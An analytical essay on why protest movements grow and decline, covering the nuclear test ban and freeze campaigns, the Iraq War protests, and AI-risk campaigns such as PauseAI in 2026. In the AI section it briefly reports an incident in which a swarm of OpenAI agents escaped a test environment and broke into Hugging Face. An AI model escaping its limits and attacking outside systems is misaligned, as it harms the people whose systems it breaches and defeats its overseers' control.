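However, numbing can't explain why activism collapsed when it did. Americans lived with the possibility of annihilation, the supposed cause of the numbing, in both 1960 and 1970, yet they marched against nuclear weapons in 1960 and mostly ignored them in 1970. Boyer raised this objection to Lifton and also to writers who blamed the Pentagon and its contractors, since their interest in a quiet public was strong throughout the period. If numbing had deepened as the arsenals grew, the revival of protest around 1980, when the arsenals were larger still, would be hard to explain.

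Even constant numbing can matter in combination with something that varies. If most people are always ready to stop thinking about nuclear war, modest good news may be enough to let them. The news would explain when they stopped, and numbing would explain why such a small change had such a large effect. Boyer kept roughly this version of Lifton's idea, treating numbing as a tendency that politics and culture can reinforce or counteract, and looked for conditions that had changed.

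### Boyer's five explanations

Boyer found five reasons for the collapse in activism. First, the treaties made people think the danger was shrinking. Second, nuclear weapons lost their immediacy. Tests no longer produced mushroom clouds to televise or fallout to measure, and memories of Hiroshima faded. In 1970, two sociologists in Missouri showed a documentary about the victims of the bombings to students, who were more opposed to nuclear war immediately afterward. Boyer wondered whether the effect lasted any longer than the caution drivers feel after passing a bad accident.

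Third, nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image. Thirty-seven plants were operating by 1973, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, promised cheap energy and medical wonders. He once gave a speech on whether to fear the nuclear future without mentioning weapons.

The fourth explanation is that nuclear strategy became harder to argue with and more comforting. A small circle of experts with secret data and computer simulations took it over, and ordinary citizens had little chance of following the debate. The experts' theory of deterrence held that each side stockpiled weapons only to make the other afraid to attack. If both sides could be sure of destroying an attacker, the weapons might never be used, so people could see a growing arsenal as making them safer.

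Finally, the Vietnam War gave activists a more urgent cause, because it was killing people every week while nuclear war remained hypothetical. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and the board decided that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. When Gallup asked people in 1969 for the two or three most important national problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent the danger of nuclear war. SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name that year.

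All five reasons could plausibly explain why the silence lasted until the late 1970s, but only apparent progress and lost immediacy fit the timing of its start well. The other three came too late to have started it. The nuclear power program gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, and deterrence theory became prominent in public toward the end of the decade. The major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965, nearly a year after the student union's last convention, although a peace group at the University of Wisconsin had already dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963.

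The treaty was a sign of progress and also moved the explosions out of sight, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. One comparison of Gallup polls suggests that the lost immediacy mattered more to the general public. If the treaty had convinced people that the conflict was ending, more of them should have thought a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible. But 48 percent thought so in June 1963, 44 percent in August, a few weeks after the agreement, and 47 percent the following March. These differences are within the usual margin of error, so the polls show no sign of the euphoria in the press.

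Most people may also not have known how much the treaty allowed. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys and found that Americans were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of arms control talks and agreements, and that very few knew any details. Someone who had heard that nuclear testing was over would have had no reason to keep worrying about it.

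By contrast, there is direct evidence that the treaty reassured activists. A manifesto SDS wrote soon after the announcement cited the treaty as proof that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and understood that this would require agreements with Moscow. SDS trusted the administration on little else. It expected wars against revolutionaries in poor countries and made these its main foreign policy concern. Its organizers then went to work in American slums, where they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

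Many of these activists had come from the nuclear campaign. Todd Gitlin, who helped lead the Washington march of February 1962, was president of SDS by the following year. They had learned to organize in the test ban movement but disliked SANE, which had excluded communists in 1960 after a senator accused it of harboring them, and which tightly controlled its student branch. The student branch left, but student protest grew rapidly over the next two years, so the split didn't weaken the campaign at first. Once the treaty had removed the most pressing reason to work on nuclear weapons, however, these students had no loyalty to SANE to keep them in the campaign. Activism on nuclear weapons therefore declined while protest overall increased, and much of the organizational base survived but worked for other causes.

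### Tension and access

Boyer also reports that public opposition to testing fell when tension between the superpowers rose and surged when tension eased. A simple threat theory predicts the opposite, since a crisis should make people more eager to restrain the weapons. Opportunity explains the pattern better, because a test ban needed Soviet cooperation, and people may have supported one more readily when the Soviets seemed likely to cooperate.

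However, a threat theorist could reasonably reply that a crisis makes the enemy look more dangerous as well as the weapons, and that people who feared a Soviet attack may have wanted the United States to keep testing so as not to fall behind. If people in a crisis still wanted a ban but thought it was out of reach, that favors the opportunity explanation, but if they had come to think a ban was dangerous, they were responding to a different threat.

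The pattern also concerns opinion rather than participation. Women Strike for Peace emerged in 1961, when fear of war was high, the Soviets had resumed atmospheric tests and the confrontation over Berlin was at its worst. A crisis may therefore reduce public support for a ban while bringing the committed minority into the streets. This would fit Meyer's finding that activists against nuclear weapons reached their widest audience when official policy looked most hostile.

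By the end, the campaign also had excellent access to the government. SANE's cochairman, Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new test ban negotiations. According to Wittner, Kennedy's science adviser thought that Linus Pauling, SANE and Women Strike for Peace had done the most to move the president toward a treaty. This may overstate their influence, since Wittner was addressing a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders their own reasons to negotiate. Even so, members had good reason to believe their efforts had worked.

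The movement did very little to use its victory to demand a ban on underground tests or cuts in the arsenals, which suggests that efficacy and access are not enough to sustain a movement. Perhaps the treaty reduced people's sense of danger more than it increased their sense of efficacy. SANE's leaders could also reach the White House without a march, so they had less need to keep supporters mobilized.

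### Exhaustion and the marches abroad

Wittner explains the decline much as Boyer does. He writes that the treaty and détente, the gradual relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union, convinced many activists that the era of nuclear crisis was over, and that Vietnam and other causes drew them away. He adds that some retired to private life, exhausted by a decade of campaigning. Exhaustion probably did affect the veterans, but it can't explain why so few new people replaced them, and the students who moved to SDS evidently still had the energy to protest.

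His evidence from other countries also complicates the American story. In an earlier chapter, *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), he estimated that 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in thirteen countries at Easter 1962. By 1964, the year after the treaty, the number had risen to half a million in twenty countries. Some of the increase came from the additional countries, but the total should have fallen if relief at the treaty were enough to make most activists stop marching. The campaigns abroad faded later in the decade. In Britain, growing protests against the Vietnam War overshadowed the antinuclear groups in the mid-1960s.

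## The nuclear freeze and the Iraq War protests: receding threat or better access?

Protest against nuclear weapons returned to the United States around 1980 and soon outgrew the test ban campaign. Within a few years it was shrinking, and a generation later the movement against the Iraq War collapsed in much the same way, even though the weapons and the wars remained. People may have stopped protesting because the danger seemed to be receding, or because they now had allies in government to act for them. The difference matters because people who switched from marching to lobbying are still working on the problem, unlike people who stopped because they felt safe.

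### The demand for a freeze

The best-known version of the freeze came from Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher who had started as a typist at a peace institute in Stockholm. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, she learned there that test ban talks had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three, and she wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

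In April 1980 Forsberg published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By her figures they had more than 50,000 weapons and planned to build another 20,000. A freeze would have stopped the buildup that the 1963 treaty had allowed to continue. It would not have removed any existing weapons, but Forsberg meant it as a first step toward reductions.

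The freeze campaign was growing before Ronald Reagan became president. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, a second treaty limiting missiles had stalled in the Senate, and President Carter had made limited nuclear war part of official strategy. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed a freeze by about three to two. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* notes that the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan won, so many people probably voted for both a tougher president and a halt to the arms race.

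Reagan's early policies then made the campaign national. He introduced the largest peacetime defense budget in American history, and members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. By the end of his first year, more than half of Americans polled thought he took nuclear risks. In March 1981, 16 towns in Vermont and New Hampshire had endorsed a freeze. A year later, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns did. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, the largest in the country's history up to then. Voters in several states approved freeze measures that November.

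This looks like mobilization by threat, but Reagan's first two years can't separate the two explanations, because his hostility to arms control also took away the access that moderate activists had enjoyed under earlier presidents. Support for the freeze also didn't depend entirely on fear. In a March 1982 *Newsweek* poll cited by Maar, 60 percent of people favored a freeze, but only a third thought Reagan's policies were making nuclear war more likely, so at least four in ten supporters must have had some other reason. The people who marched may have been more frightened than those who only expressed support in a poll.

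### Absorbed or reassured?

The movement declined after the 1982 midterm elections. In Meyer's account, Congress and the Democratic Party absorbed it. Maar's research shows how this could happen. Politicians saw that the freeze was popular, endorsed it and won elections with its help. The campaign shifted its attention from towns to Washington, where its new allies compromised on the wording of a freeze resolution. The House endorsed a version of the freeze, but the arms race continued, and the freeze was not a deciding issue in the 1984 presidential election.

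The campaign's strategy made it easy to absorb. At a conference in March 1981, organizers decided to concentrate on the freeze and avoid broader criticism of American foreign policy. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class." In California, a wealthy backer had organizers delete a line about moving money from weapons to social programs, because polls suggested it could lose them nearly 10 percent of voters. *Calling to Halt* argues that this moderation brought in huge numbers of people but made it easier for national leaders to offer rhetoric instead of concessions. The campaign had no militant wing to make trouble when leaders did this.

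The rival explanation is that renewed arms talks and a milder tone from the White House calmed people's fears. Reagan's advisers hoped they would. In an April 1982 memo, one adviser recommended against deriding freeze supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots. Another argued that the administration could win over a significant part of the movement only by adopting the language of a freeze. In 1983, before the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, staff chose not to dispute how terrible a nuclear war would be. They wanted viewers to conclude that Reagan's policies were the best way to prevent one.

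The dates are a problem for this explanation. The START arms talks, which Reagan proposed in the fall of 1981, made no progress. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, and the two governments did not resume negotiations until March 1985, when the movement was already in decline. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and nearly 100 million people had watched *The Day After* that November. It's hard to argue that people had forgotten about nuclear war, even if a large audience isn't a measure of fear. Successful talks can't have started the decline, though they could have kept the movement from recovering later in the decade.

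The Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced in March 1983, is a better candidate. He proposed a system, soon nicknamed "Star Wars," that would shoot down incoming missiles. The system did not exist, but the promise of protection could have made people feel safer. Maar thinks the initiative took the momentum away from the freeze. It may have done so by changing what politicians and journalists talked about rather than by reassuring the people who had marched. To tell which, researchers would need to know how afraid the marchers were before and after the announcement.

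Absorption fits the timing better, but most of the evidence for it concerns leaders and legislators. It shows that the issue moved into Congress but doesn't establish that the people from the Vermont town meetings moved with it. Some may have given money to a candidate, and others may have thought they had done their part by voting. The campaign also had problems that had little to do with either threat or access. Pam Solo, a senior staff member, later described power struggles, poor coordination and a faltering educational strategy. Some decline was likely whatever the government did, because the campaign had drawn the largest rally in the nation's history, and few movements can repeat a turnout of that size.

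### Which peace groups survived

The end of the Cold War was another test for the groups that remained. In 1995, Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo published a study of which peace organizations disbanded in those years, using surveys from 1988 and 1992. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) describes the surveys in detail.

The researchers first surveyed every group in a national directory that reported a budget of at least $30,000 a year, and a random 5 percent of the other groups. They received replies from 272 of the larger-budget groups and 139 of the others, 411 in all. Four years later they tried to reach all 411 again. They confirmed that 57 had closed or given up peace work, and presumed that another 33 were gone because nobody answered the phone and the post office returned their mail.

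Colwell and Bond's counts imply that 14 percent of the larger groups (39 of 272) disbanded, compared with 37 percent of the smaller ones (51 of 139). More than nine-tenths of the groups in the directory were small, so the rate for the whole movement was probably closer to 37 percent. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a group run from a volunteer's home could seem to have disbanded when the volunteer had only moved.

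Money and staff probably helped the larger groups survive, but those groups were also older. Two-thirds of the smaller groups had formed between 1980 and 1987, compared with 47 percent of the larger ones. The smaller groups may have disbanded because they had little money, or because their founders had been alarmed by Reagan and no longer were.

These deaths are some of the better evidence for the threat explanation. Republicans held the White House in 1988 and 1992, so peace groups had not gained a friendly president, but the Soviet bloc had collapsed and nuclear war seemed much less likely. In this case the reassurance was at least partly justified. However, the number of groups listed in the directory had begun to fall before the Cold War ended, from 8,800 in 1986 to 7,700 a year later.

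The surveys also allow a rough test of whether groups were replacing protest with conventional politics. If they were, lobbying and election work should have held steady or increased while protest declined. The table shows the percentage of groups that reported each activity.

| Activity | Larger groups, 1988 | Larger groups, 1992 | Smaller groups, 1988 | Smaller groups, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
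| Joined a rally or demonstration | 70 | 57 | 72 | 69 |
| Visited members of Congress | 70 | 52 | 63 | 42 |
| Monitored arms control legislation | 62 | 43 | 57 | 42 |
| Testified at congressional hearings | 27 | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Urged members to work for or fund peace-minded candidates | 29 | 12 | 40 | 25 |

Lobbying and election work fell along with protest, and by more percentage points in most cases. Since the 1992 figures come only from groups that had survived, the movement as a whole must have declined even further. The Gulf War of 1991 probably kept the figure for rallies higher than it would otherwise have been. These results count against the idea that peace groups switched from protest to lobbying and election work at the end of the Cold War. But they provide little evidence about 1983 and 1984, when Meyer's explanation would apply, because the groups could already have moved into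 lobbying and begun to leave it by 1988.

The groups that survived didn't always keep nuclear disarmament as a priority. In 1988 both larger and smaller groups ranked eliminating nuclear weapons among their three most important goals, but by 1992 neither did. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, which draws on the same surveys, also found that groups had moved away from presenting the problem of peace in terms of the nuclear standoff between the superpowers. Yet the surviving groups could still respond to a new danger. More than a third of the larger groups had members at the national demonstration against the Gulf War in Washington, and on average the groups said this war had affected them more than the changes in the Soviet bloc.

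A group with several goals can survive by turning to another one, as SANE did with Vietnam, but a single-issue group has less room to do this. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) compared two American women's suffrage organizations between 1910 and 1930 and found that single-issue organizations react more quickly to political changes around them. The freeze campaign had limited itself to one demand in order to grow. That choice may also have made it more fragile, although a comparison of two organizations from another era is weak evidence for this.

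### Why the Iraq War protests shrank

The largest protests against the Iraq War took place before the war began. On February 15, 2003, between 15 and 30 million people protested around the world, according to an estimate in Waging Nonviolence (2026). Some of them were probably too dispirited by the invasion to return. But the organizers had built coalitions that could still bring out large crowds four years later.

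Michael Heaney, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and Fabio Rojas, a sociologist at Indiana University, studied what happened next in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). From January 2007 to December 2009 they surveyed 5,398 demonstrators at 27 protests, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They asked people about their party, the organizations they belonged to, their reasons for coming and their views on the war. They also interviewed 40 movement leaders and observed planning meetings, vigils and lobbying days.

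The largest anti-war protest studied, on January 27, 2007, drew more than 100,000 people. By October 2009, protests were drawing only hundreds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* summary in Bet On It's *How Pacifist Was the Last Anti-War Movement?*. Over the same period, the share of protesters who were Democrats fell from about half to roughly a fifth.

Much of this change in membership came after Barack Obama took office. *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release, reports that the Democratic share fell from 37 percent in January 2009 to 19 percent in November, while the third-party share rose from 16 to 34 percent. Yet Obama kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in Afghanistan. Heaney thought the movement should have been furious and protested more.

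Heaney and Rojas explain the decline by three mechanisms that work together.

The first explanation is that the perceived threat changed. Democrats with strongly anti-Republican views were more likely to attend the protests, so for many of them the threat was partly President Bush and his party. That threat began to recede when Democrats won Congress in 2006 and largely disappeared when they won the presidency in 2008, regardless of what happened in the wars.

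The second mechanism, party identity, affected how people judged the new government and how they spent their time. Heaney and Rojas (2015) argue in *Social Movements in a Polarized America* that people's attachment to their party tended to be stronger and last longer than their attachment to the movement. A Democrat who had marched against Bush's war could read Obama's ambiguous policy more charitably and turn to his health care bill.

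*Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* reports that the loss of Democrats broke up the movement's largest and broadest coalition. The smaller, more radical coalitions that replaced it were more hostile to Obama, which probably made the remaining Democrats less comfortable.

#### How much did the departing Democrats explain?

The third mechanism must explain more of the decline in turnout than it may seem to. If Democrats made up half of a crowd of 100,000 and all of them left, 50,000 people would still come. If only 500 people came instead, a fifth of them Democrats, the number of Democrats would have fallen by 99.8 percent, from 50,000 to 100, but the number of others would also have fallen by 99.2 percent, from 50,000 to 400.

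The same is true within 2009. Imagine a protest of 1,000 people in January, with 370 Democrats and 630 others. If all the others were still coming in November and made up 81 percent of the crowd, there would be about 148 Democrats and 778 people in total. The change in the Democratic share could therefore account for a 22 percent fall in attendance. The drop from 100,000 to 500 probably overstates the real decline, because it compares one big national march with ordinary rallies. Even so, something else must have kept non-Democrats away.

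Broken coalitions could explain why independents left too, since people stay home when the group that rents the buses and publicizes the march collapses. But an earlier study by the same researchers, *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (Heaney and Rojas, 2008), found that when an antiwar coalition split, existing networks softened the damage and other groups took over some of the work of connecting people. Perhaps this stopped working once the money and the Democratic groups had gone. Independents may also have had their own reasons to leave, such as the improving news from Iraq. American deaths there fell sharply after 2007, and in late 2008 Bush signed an agreement to withdraw all American troops by the end of 2011.

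#### Other causes

The surveys reached only people who were still protesting. A fall in the Democratic share reasonably suggests that Democrats left, but the surveys couldn't ask them why. They may have believed Obama would end the wars, lost interest in them, disliked the radicals who now ran the rallies or taken a second job. The surveys also didn't follow the same individuals from one protest to the next, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

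The financial crisis peaked just before Obama's election, which makes it harder to tell why the protests declined. Donations became scarce, many people were worried about their jobs, and activists had been protesting for six or seven years. Heaney and Rojas accept that burnout and lack of money contributed. But they reply that individuals, organizations, legislators and funders who identified with the Democrats withdrew disproportionately, and a recession should affect people regardless of party.

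That argument is good but not conclusive. Third-party members who attend antiwar rallies tend to be unusually committed, while the larger group of occasional participants usually leaves first, whatever the cause. If Democrats made up most of that group, exhaustion, a recession or bad weather would also have reduced their share of the protesters. A fairer test would compare Democrats and non-Democrats who had been equally active before the election.

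Later events support the partisan explanation. In September 2013, when Obama was considering air strikes on Syria, the researchers surveyed rallies in four cities. *Party in the Street* (2015) reports that each rally drew a few hundred people and that only 19 percent of the 227 people surveyed were Democrats. By then the worst of the financial crisis was over, and anyone tired in 2009 had had four years to rest. But the possible strikes were a smaller threat than a ground war, and the Syria crisis passed within weeks.

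The Tea Party, a conservative movement that emerged in 2009 in opposition to Obama, seems to have followed a similar course to the antiwar movement. Its rallies dwindled after Republicans won the House of Representatives in the 2010 midterm elections, although Obama was still president. It had even closer links to the Republican Party than the antiwar movement had to the Democrats, according to a passage from Heaney and Rojas's book that Econlib (2015) quotes.

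#### A friend in the White House

A simple theory of opportunity predicts more protest after 2008, because protesters had rarely had a better chance of being heard. Obama had spoken at a rally against the Iraq War in October 2002, when he was a state senator, and his party now controlled both houses of Congress. Protest fell instead. Eisinger's curve and Meyer's account of peace activism are both consistent with this fall, since people with good access don't need to march.

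But if people had exchanged protest for access, they should have used that access. ZNetwork quotes the book's finding that after the 2006 elections, just when movement leaders were best placed to pressure Congress, they stopped sponsoring lobbying days. This is probably the most important evidence against a straightforward shift into institutional politics. Some activists did go to work on Obama's campaign, which was institutional politics of a kind, but electing a president who has criticized a war isn't the same as pressing him to end it.

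An ally in office can also reduce perceived danger directly. In the earlier formula, L × p × r, a friendly president may increase r, the share of the danger activists think they can remove, but he also lowers p, the chance they assign to the harm if they do nothing, because they expect him to deal with it. Members of his party have a further reason not to protest, since doing so may embarrass someone they want to succeed. Participation can therefore fall even though each protester would have more influence than before.

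The Iraq case is more worrying than the freeze for anyone concerned about catastrophic risk. Freeze supporters at least saw Congress debate their proposal, while many antiwar Democrats seem to have relaxed because they trusted Obama, before he had changed much. Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* quotes Heaney and Rojas as finding more continuity than change between Bush's and Obama's war policies. Obama did withdraw from Iraq in 2011, which their critics could cite as evidence that the trust was not entirely misplaced, but Bush had already agreed to that date.

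### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Attendance figures alone can't show whether people stopped protesting because they felt safe, found a better way to exert influence or were exhausted. *Understanding the Death of Social Movement Organizations* (2014) distinguishes several kinds of demobilization: individuals leave, ideas shift, activities change and organizations cease to exist. Any of these can happen without the others. The three explanations differ in who would leave, when, and what those people would believe and do afterward.

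| Explanation | Who leaves first | When | What they believe about the danger | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding threat | People who joined because of alarming news | After reassuring news, whichever party governs | It is smaller | Stop working on the issue |
| Better access | People with political skills and contacts | When officials become willing to listen | It is as large as before | Lobby, campaign or take government jobs |
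| Party loyalty | Supporters of the party that has won | After an election, before policy changes | It is in good hands | Work on the party's other priorities |
| Broken coalition | People who came through member groups | After organizers stop calling | It is as large as before | Come back if someone asks them |
| Exhaustion | People who have done the most for longest | Gradually, often after a long campaign | It is as large as before | Withdraw from most activism |

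For the Iraq War protests, the evidence on who left and when is fairly good and favors party loyalty as the explanation. Democrats left at a higher rate, and they began leaving after the 2006 elections, while Bush was sending more troops to Iraq. It is hard to attribute that timing to a receding danger from the war. The evidence on protesters' beliefs and later activities is thin, and it matters most for deciding whether they had been reassured or had changed tactics. For the freeze, researchers know roughly when the movement declined but little about who left or where they went.

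Better evidence would require following people after they leave the movement. Researchers could collect contact details at a large protest and interview the same people every few months about how likely and how severe they thought the danger was, whether they thought protest or lobbying could reduce it, and what they had done about it since the last interview. They would have to record these beliefs before people quit, because someone who quits for lack of time may later say that the problem no longer seemed serious, which is a more comfortable reason.

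An experiment could test the role of organization more directly. Researchers could randomly invite some former protesters to a march, invite others to a meeting with their representative, and leave a third group uninvited. If people stopped protesting because the coalition broke up, many should accept either invitation. People who had switched to working through officials should prefer the meeting. People who no longer saw a danger should mostly decline both, but so should exhausted people, so the interviews would still be needed to tell these two groups apart.

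Even with this evidence, some cases would remain mixed. A Democrat who left the antiwar movement in 2009 because she trusted Obama to end the wars was both reassured about the danger and confident in her access, and she might not have known which mattered more. Her response when Obama later sent more troops to Afghanistan would be the most revealing. If she noticed the escalation and still stayed home, either it had not changed her view of the danger, or it had but this no longer gave her a reason to act.

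## What has brought people into campaigns on AI risk

The campaigns on AI risk are too young to have declined as the nuclear freeze and the movement against the Iraq War did. Several were still growing in the autumn of 2026, so they offer some evidence on why people join but almost none on why they leave.

PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Pull the Plug, which began in Britain around the end of 2025, disrupts industry events and wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. Stop the AI Race, which the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi leads, asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly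 do the same.

### How large the marches were

Attendance at the main marches for which there are published counts grew from tens to hundreds.

| Date | Place | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | About 20 |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 |
| July 2026 | San Francisco | 200 to 400 |
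| August 2026 | Prague | A few dozen at most |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds |

Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes the 2024 figure from a *Wired* report. For February 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 by including an assembly held after the march. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 and called the protest the largest ever to focus on AI.

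The San Francisco counts are harder to reconcile. Trazzi himself supplied the March figure. For July, Financial Express (2026) reported about 400 marchers, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* gave the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s count of a little over 200. Depending on which July count is right, attendance there either doubled in four months or barely changed.

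Alarming news explains little of the growth up to July. In the week of the February march, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated the headlines. Transformer's reporter expected every protester to bring it up, but the ones the reporter asked hadn't been following it.

The organizational base had changed since the previous summer. PauseAI now had a partner in Pull the Plug, whose founders included Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. A charity that was coordinating protests against data centers across Britain that weekend also supported the march. *March Against the Machines* (2026) presented Pull the Plug and PauseAI, among other groups, to Extinction Rebellion UK's supporters. Climate protest had shrunk since 2019, but some of its organizers were still looking for something to do, much as students from the test ban campaign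 had taken their skills to SDS.

The July march in San Francisco also can't have been a response to the summer's best-known incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the website Hugging Face, because the public did not yet know about the attack.

PauseAI's Czech branch hoped for at least 500 people at its Prague protest on August 31, but Lupa.cz's *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon* estimated a few dozen at most. An earlier protest there had drawn eight. The branch had existed formally only since December 2025, the speeches were poor enough to drive some people away, and supporters from Brno spent nearly two hours stuck on a train. Czechs and Londoners could read the same news about rogue agents, so the difference in turnout between Prague and London probably had more to do with organization and local politics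 than with the threat, much like the difference among California cities in 2006.

The November march in London is the only one in the table that followed the full run of alarming news. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported only that hundreds attended, which could mean fewer people than in February or twice as many. PauseAI's British branch organized the march, apparently without Pull the Plug, so even an equal turnout might mean that more people came for PauseAI's own cause. But there is no sign of the very large increase that the group's sign-up figures might suggest.

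### Sign-ups after the alarms

Those figures appeared in a *Guardian* article from early October 2026, which Formosa Deportiva reposted. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian site Srednja.hr, also credits them to the *Guardian*. After the Hugging Face incident, volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week. In September, 681 people signed up in the week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

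The figures are PauseAI's own, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked them. They cover a federation active in 17 countries, so the peak week averages 40 people per country. Signing up to volunteer also takes much less effort than volunteering. Still, an increase from about 50 a week to 681 is far too large to be ordinary variation, and PauseAI would have little reason to misreport when it happened.

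Sign-ups rose after a frightening incident and rose much further after a frightening warning, which suggests that threat drove them, as with the suddenly imposed grievance of a nuclear accident. But opportunity may also have contributed, because people who wanted AI development to slow down were gaining allies. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that in late July more than 1,200 employees of the large American AI companies signed a letter calling for international coordination and slower development of the most advanced systems. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen.

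On September 14, by contrast, US President Donald Trump dismissed the risk of extinction from AI as a hoax, and around the end of the month he said he wanted the companies to "self-police."

Most of these events could have raised both fear and hope.

| Event in 2026 | Reason for more fear | Reason for more hope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) | AI systems escaped their limits and did harm | Campaigners had a real incident to point to |
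| Employees' letter (late July) | The people building AI were worried | The campaign had allies inside the companies |
| Coxon's resignation (September 8) | An insider thought everyone might die | An insider had taken the campaign's side in public |
| Executives back a slower pace (mid-September) | Even the companies thought they were moving too fast | They might accept limits |
| Trump prefers self-policing (late September) | The danger would go unregulated | None in Washington, though other governments might act |

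The employees' letter appeared soon after the Hugging Face attack became public, so the first rise in sign-ups followed both. Amodei's call came within days of Coxon's resignation and was partly a response to warnings like his. Weekly counts can't separate the people who joined because Coxon had frightened them from those who joined because the industry seemed ready to make concessions. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the 681 sign-ups, and volunteers there may have recruited some of the new members in person.

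Daily sign-up counts would help a great deal in judging whether threat or opportunity drew people in. If most of the 681 people joined in the first two or three days after Coxon's resignation, before Amodei had published anything, hope that the companies would cooperate could not have been the cause. A second jump after Amodei's call would support opportunity, though not conclusively, since his statement was alarming too. PauseAI presumably has the date of every sign-up and could publish the daily counts.

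Trump's position raised the threat while reducing the chance of federal action. The *Guardian* suggested that he might be one of the movement's most important recruiters, but it gave no sign-up figures for the days after his announcement. Even a rise in sign-ups would not settle whether threat or opportunity drove it, because Meyer could attribute it to middle-class people losing their usual access, and a threat theorist could attribute it to people expecting more harm.

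### Losing the inside route

The longer history gives the access explanation some support. For years, most people who worked on AI safety avoided protest. They took jobs in government, at think tanks or at AI companies, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with some gains, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Super PACs backed by more than $100 million had also begun to support candidates who favored rapid AI development.

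PauseAI's London protest attracted about 20 people in 2024, when working through insiders seemed to be effective. By 2026, much of what insiders had won was gone, and marches attracted hundreds. Meyer would expect this pattern in a movement whose early members were well connected and educated.

But the growth happened in London at least as much as in San Francisco, and British campaigners were gaining access. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that by June 2026 more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians and organizes no demonstrations. AI systems also became much more capable over the same two years, and the groups had time to recruit. With so many changes at once and only a handful of marches, the series can't establish that lost access brought people out.

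### Alarm as a source of hope

PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, linked threat and opportunity more directly. He told the *Guardian* that the surge of worrying news had given him hope that "we could actually survive this situation," because so many people were suddenly becoming aware of it.

His reasoning makes sense for a committed activist. Fournes already thought the danger was extreme, so another incident may not have changed his estimate of it much, but it seems to have made him expect more people to help and a larger crowd at the next march. The same news can therefore raise perceived danger for a newcomer and perceived efficacy for someone who has campaigned for years. Reassuring news might make people expect a smaller crowd.

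This is one leader's account, and the head of a campaign has good reason to sound hopeful to a newspaper. But he also says that many of the campaign's volunteers decided to give the cause far more of their time, as his account would predict.

Emma, the recruit whom the *Guardian* followed most closely, also had both motives. A 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action, she joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm over the rogue agents and then Coxon's warning. She helped disrupt a dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and said she wanted to show others that they need not feel powerless or believe it was too late. It seems that fear made her look for something to do, and the chance to confront executives in person made this group worth joining. Someone equally afraid but with no such group nearby might have stayed at home, as many people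 in Prague evidently did.

### Opinion before and after the summer

Sign-ups can't show whether the general public had become more afraid. To measure that, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after the incidents, and few of the published polls were done this way.

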